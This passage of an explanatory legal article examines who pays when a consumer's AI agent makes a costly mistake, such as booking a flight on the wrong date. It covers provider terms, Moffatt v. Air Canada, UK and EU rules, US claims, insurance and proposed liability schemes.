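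If the agent had asked Daniel to approve the purchase and he had pressed "yes" on a screen showing "May 4," the provider could argue that he accepted the mistake. That argument is good if the date was easy to see, but weaker if it was in small print under a large price. Daniel can also lose his claim after the purchase if he decides to fly on May 4 and help with the wedding preparations, because a court may find that he ratified the purchase.

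His loss may be more than the $480 he paid for the wrong ticket. Suppose the right ticket would have cost $460, but costs $610 by the time he notices the mistake. He then pays $480 + $610 = $1,090 instead of $460, so the mistake costs him $630. If the provider refunds the $480, he is still $150 worse off.

### What the provider's terms leave him

Providers limit their liability in their terms. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 cap it at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a full year could recover at most $240, half the price of the ticket, and someone on the $100 plan up to $1,200. Meta's terms of service from January 2025 have a similar formula, so a person who uses only free Meta products could recover at most $100. Both companies have separate terms for some products and countries, which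 may change these figures.

A cap limits only how much the provider could owe, so Daniel must still prove that the provider is liable. Terms like these also commonly offer the service "as is" and tell users to check what the AI produces. Morgan Lewis considers such warnings less convincing when a company advertises a hands-free assistant but expects the customer to verify every detail. It advises providers to make the product and the disclaimer consistent.

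Courts don't enforce every term. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a US court might find a term that puts all responsibility on the user unconscionable, or too unfair to enforce. Consumer law in the EU and the UK restricts unfair terms more directly. But few people will spend months contesting a cap when only $480 is at stake. OpenAI's terms send most US disputes to private arbitration but still allow small claims court, which is the more realistic place for a case of this size.

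If Daniel missed the 24 hours, gave the agent his card and used a free plan, he will probably bear most of the loss. He should still complain to the provider, which may refund him to keep a customer. Saving his original message first would help.

### When the agent works for the business

The best-known ruling on an AI's mistake about air travel is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but Air Canada refused the reduction because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. A page linked in the chatbot's answer gave the correct policy.

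Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

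The UK takes a similar position. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 9, 2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance covers agents that answer questions, process refunds or run marketing campaigns, and it advises businesses to test and monitor them and fix problems quickly.

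Neither *Moffatt* nor the guidance decides Daniel's case. Moffatt relied on a false statement from the airline's own software, whereas Daniel's airline told him nothing false and his own agent made the mistake. If the principle is that people are responsible for the tools they use, it may even count against Daniel, because he was using the agent.

The provider also uses the agent to deliver a service to Daniel. The CMA gives the example of a business whose AI agent asks customers for their preferences and finds the cheapest matching deals. The agent's results must match what the customer asked for. Daniel's provider does something fairly similar, so a British regulator could act against a provider whose agent kept getting dates wrong. But the guidance doesn't establish that a customer can recover the $480 from the provider, and the *Moffatt* ruling doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada.

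### When the agent damages a home or injures someone

Suppose that in January an agent in France misreads a family's calendar and turns off the heating while the grandmother is at home. She needs hospital treatment for hypothermia. A pipe also bursts and ruins a floor that costs €9,000 to replace.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this claim much easier than Daniel's. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and a commercial agent counts even if the user pays nothing for it. The main exception is free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

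The family has to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the provider was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. One mistake doesn't automatically prove a defect, but an agent that can turn off the heating in January without checking whether anyone is at home may well be defective. The thermostat's maker might be liable too, if people could reasonably expect the device to block dangerous settings.

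Proving the claim would normally be the hardest part, since the evidence is on the provider's servers. A court can order the provider to disclose it and can presume a defect if the provider refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The provider can't use its terms to cap or exclude this liability.

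The directive wouldn't help Daniel if he lived in France. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, because product liability law is about safety and a ticket for the wrong day doesn't endanger anyone. EU legislators left bad bargains to contract law, partly because strict liability for every disappointed customer would have no obvious limit. But if an agent unlocks the back door and a burglar takes a necklace, it is uncertain whether the directive covers the loss, because the necklace is gone but not damaged.

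Timing could also cause disputes. The EU launches of dots and Muse both fall just days before the new rules take effect. Earlier products fall under the 1985 directive, which doesn't clearly cover software. But a substantial change to a product, including one made through an update, can bring it under the new rules. A provider that replaces its agent's model in February may therefore be liable for the agent under the new directive.

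### US claims and household insurance

In the United States, an injured grandmother could sue the provider for negligence. She would have to prove that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Testing records would be important evidence, especially if the provider had seen the same fault in earlier homes. She could also bring a product liability claim, but states differ on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over alleged defects in its app.

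These claims usually don't cover Daniel's fare either. Under the economic loss rule, which most states apply in some form, people generally can't sue for negligence or product liability over a purely financial loss. They have to rely on their contract, where the provider's cap applies.

The household may also be at fault. If the grandmother's family knew the agent had turned off the heating twice before and did nothing, a court could reduce their compensation, or the grandmother might have a claim against them. A babysitter who gets hurt could sue the parents as well as the provider.

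The family's insurer is often the quickest source of money for damage to the house. A typical US homeowner's policy covers a burst pipe, but it may exclude freezing damage unless the owner took reasonable care to keep the building warm. The claim could then depend on whether it was reasonable to leave the heating to an agent. A thermostat that blocks low temperatures would be good evidence for the family. Some policies cover theft only if there are signs of forced entry, and there would be none if the thief came in through a door that the agent had unlocked.

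An insurer that pays a claim can try to recover the money from the provider. It has lawyers and may have seen a hundred similar claims, so it can prove that an agent has a recurring fault much more easily than one family can. No insurer does this for Daniel, because household insurance doesn't cover a wrong ticket and ordinary travel insurance rarely does.

### Who should bear the loss

The four proposals below would change who pays for Daniel's ticket.

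| Proposal | Who bears the $480 | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict provider liability | The provider, even if it took care | Fewer errors, but also more approval requests and higher prices |
| Insurance | All users or providers, through premiums | Quick payment, and safer agents if premiums depend on error rates |
| Mandatory logs | Whoever the record shows to be at fault | Clearer instructions and fewer false claims |
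| A right to reverse | The airline, unless the provider has to compensate it | Prompt checking by users, but also refusals by sellers |

Strict liability has the advantage of putting the cost of errors on the company that can reduce them. Suppose a provider's agent books a million flights a year and gets one in 500 wrong, at an average cost of $480. The errors cost $960,000 a year. A better date check would cost the provider $200,000 and prevent half the errors, saving $480,000. If the provider has to pay for the errors, it gains $280,000 by adding the check. If its terms put the loss on users, it loses $200,000 by adding the check, unless enough users would otherwise notice the errors and leave.

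With the same invented figures, the loss is only 96 cents per booking if everyone shares it. An insurer could charge that plus its costs, and would have good reason to charge more for an agent that makes more mistakes. If every provider paid the same premium, a careful one would gain nothing from being careful. Insurers also need reliable error rates, which providers don't publish. Some insurers have been moving away from covering AI, and since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from business liability policies.

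A right to reverse a purchase is the simplest remedy for users, because they don't have to prove anything. The 24-hour rule works because an airline can usually resell a seat returned a week before departure. A broader right would be easy to abuse, because an agent could buy ten tickets, wait for the cheapest option and cancel nine. Airlines would probably respond by raising fares or blocking more agents, so the agent's provider should pay the seller's costs when the agent caused the problem.

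The other remedies work badly without logs. Goodwin advises providers to keep a record of what the user reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions. Users need access to this record too, and if the provider can't produce it, a sensible rule would be to presume the user is right.

It may also be hard to tell which company made the mistake. The law firm Ashurst describes a "many hands" problem, in which one company makes the model, another builds the system and a third offers it to customers. Daniel shouldn't have to work out which of them confused May 4 with May 14. European payment law handles a similar problem well. If a customer reports an unauthorized payment made through an outside payment service, the customer's bank normally has to refund it first and can then recover the money from the service if the service was responsible. An agent's provider could likewise refund the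 user first and then work out with its suppliers who should cover the loss.

In the United States, Senator Warner's office (2026) wants agents to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner," but such a duty would still need a remedy for mistakes such as a wrong date. British regulators have so far relied mainly on existing law. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* reports that the CMA doesn't favor sweeping new rules for now. The DRCF's joint statement of October 30, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how the four regulators will work together as more people use personal agents. On November 16, the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies that launch these products.

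Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that one shopping assistant could raise concerns for all four regulators, so coordination matters. But a joint statement can't give Daniel a new right to compensation, which would have to come from Parliament or the courts.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the four, is doing more specific work on payments. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, adds that the FCA wants financial firms to establish what a customer's agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider what liabilities they take on by accepting an agent's payments, and may refuse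 those payments if they decide the liability is too uncertain.

For purchases, the fairest approach is probably to make the provider strictly liable when its agent departs from a recorded instruction, backed by insurance so that small providers can pay. The provider would owe Daniel the full $630 if his message gave May 14, and nothing if he typed May 4 himself. If he had approved a screen that clearly showed the wrong date, they could share the loss, since both had a chance to catch the error. Instructions like "next Friday" would still cause disputes, but having to pay half of the resulting losses would give the provider a reason to make its agent ask which date the customer means.
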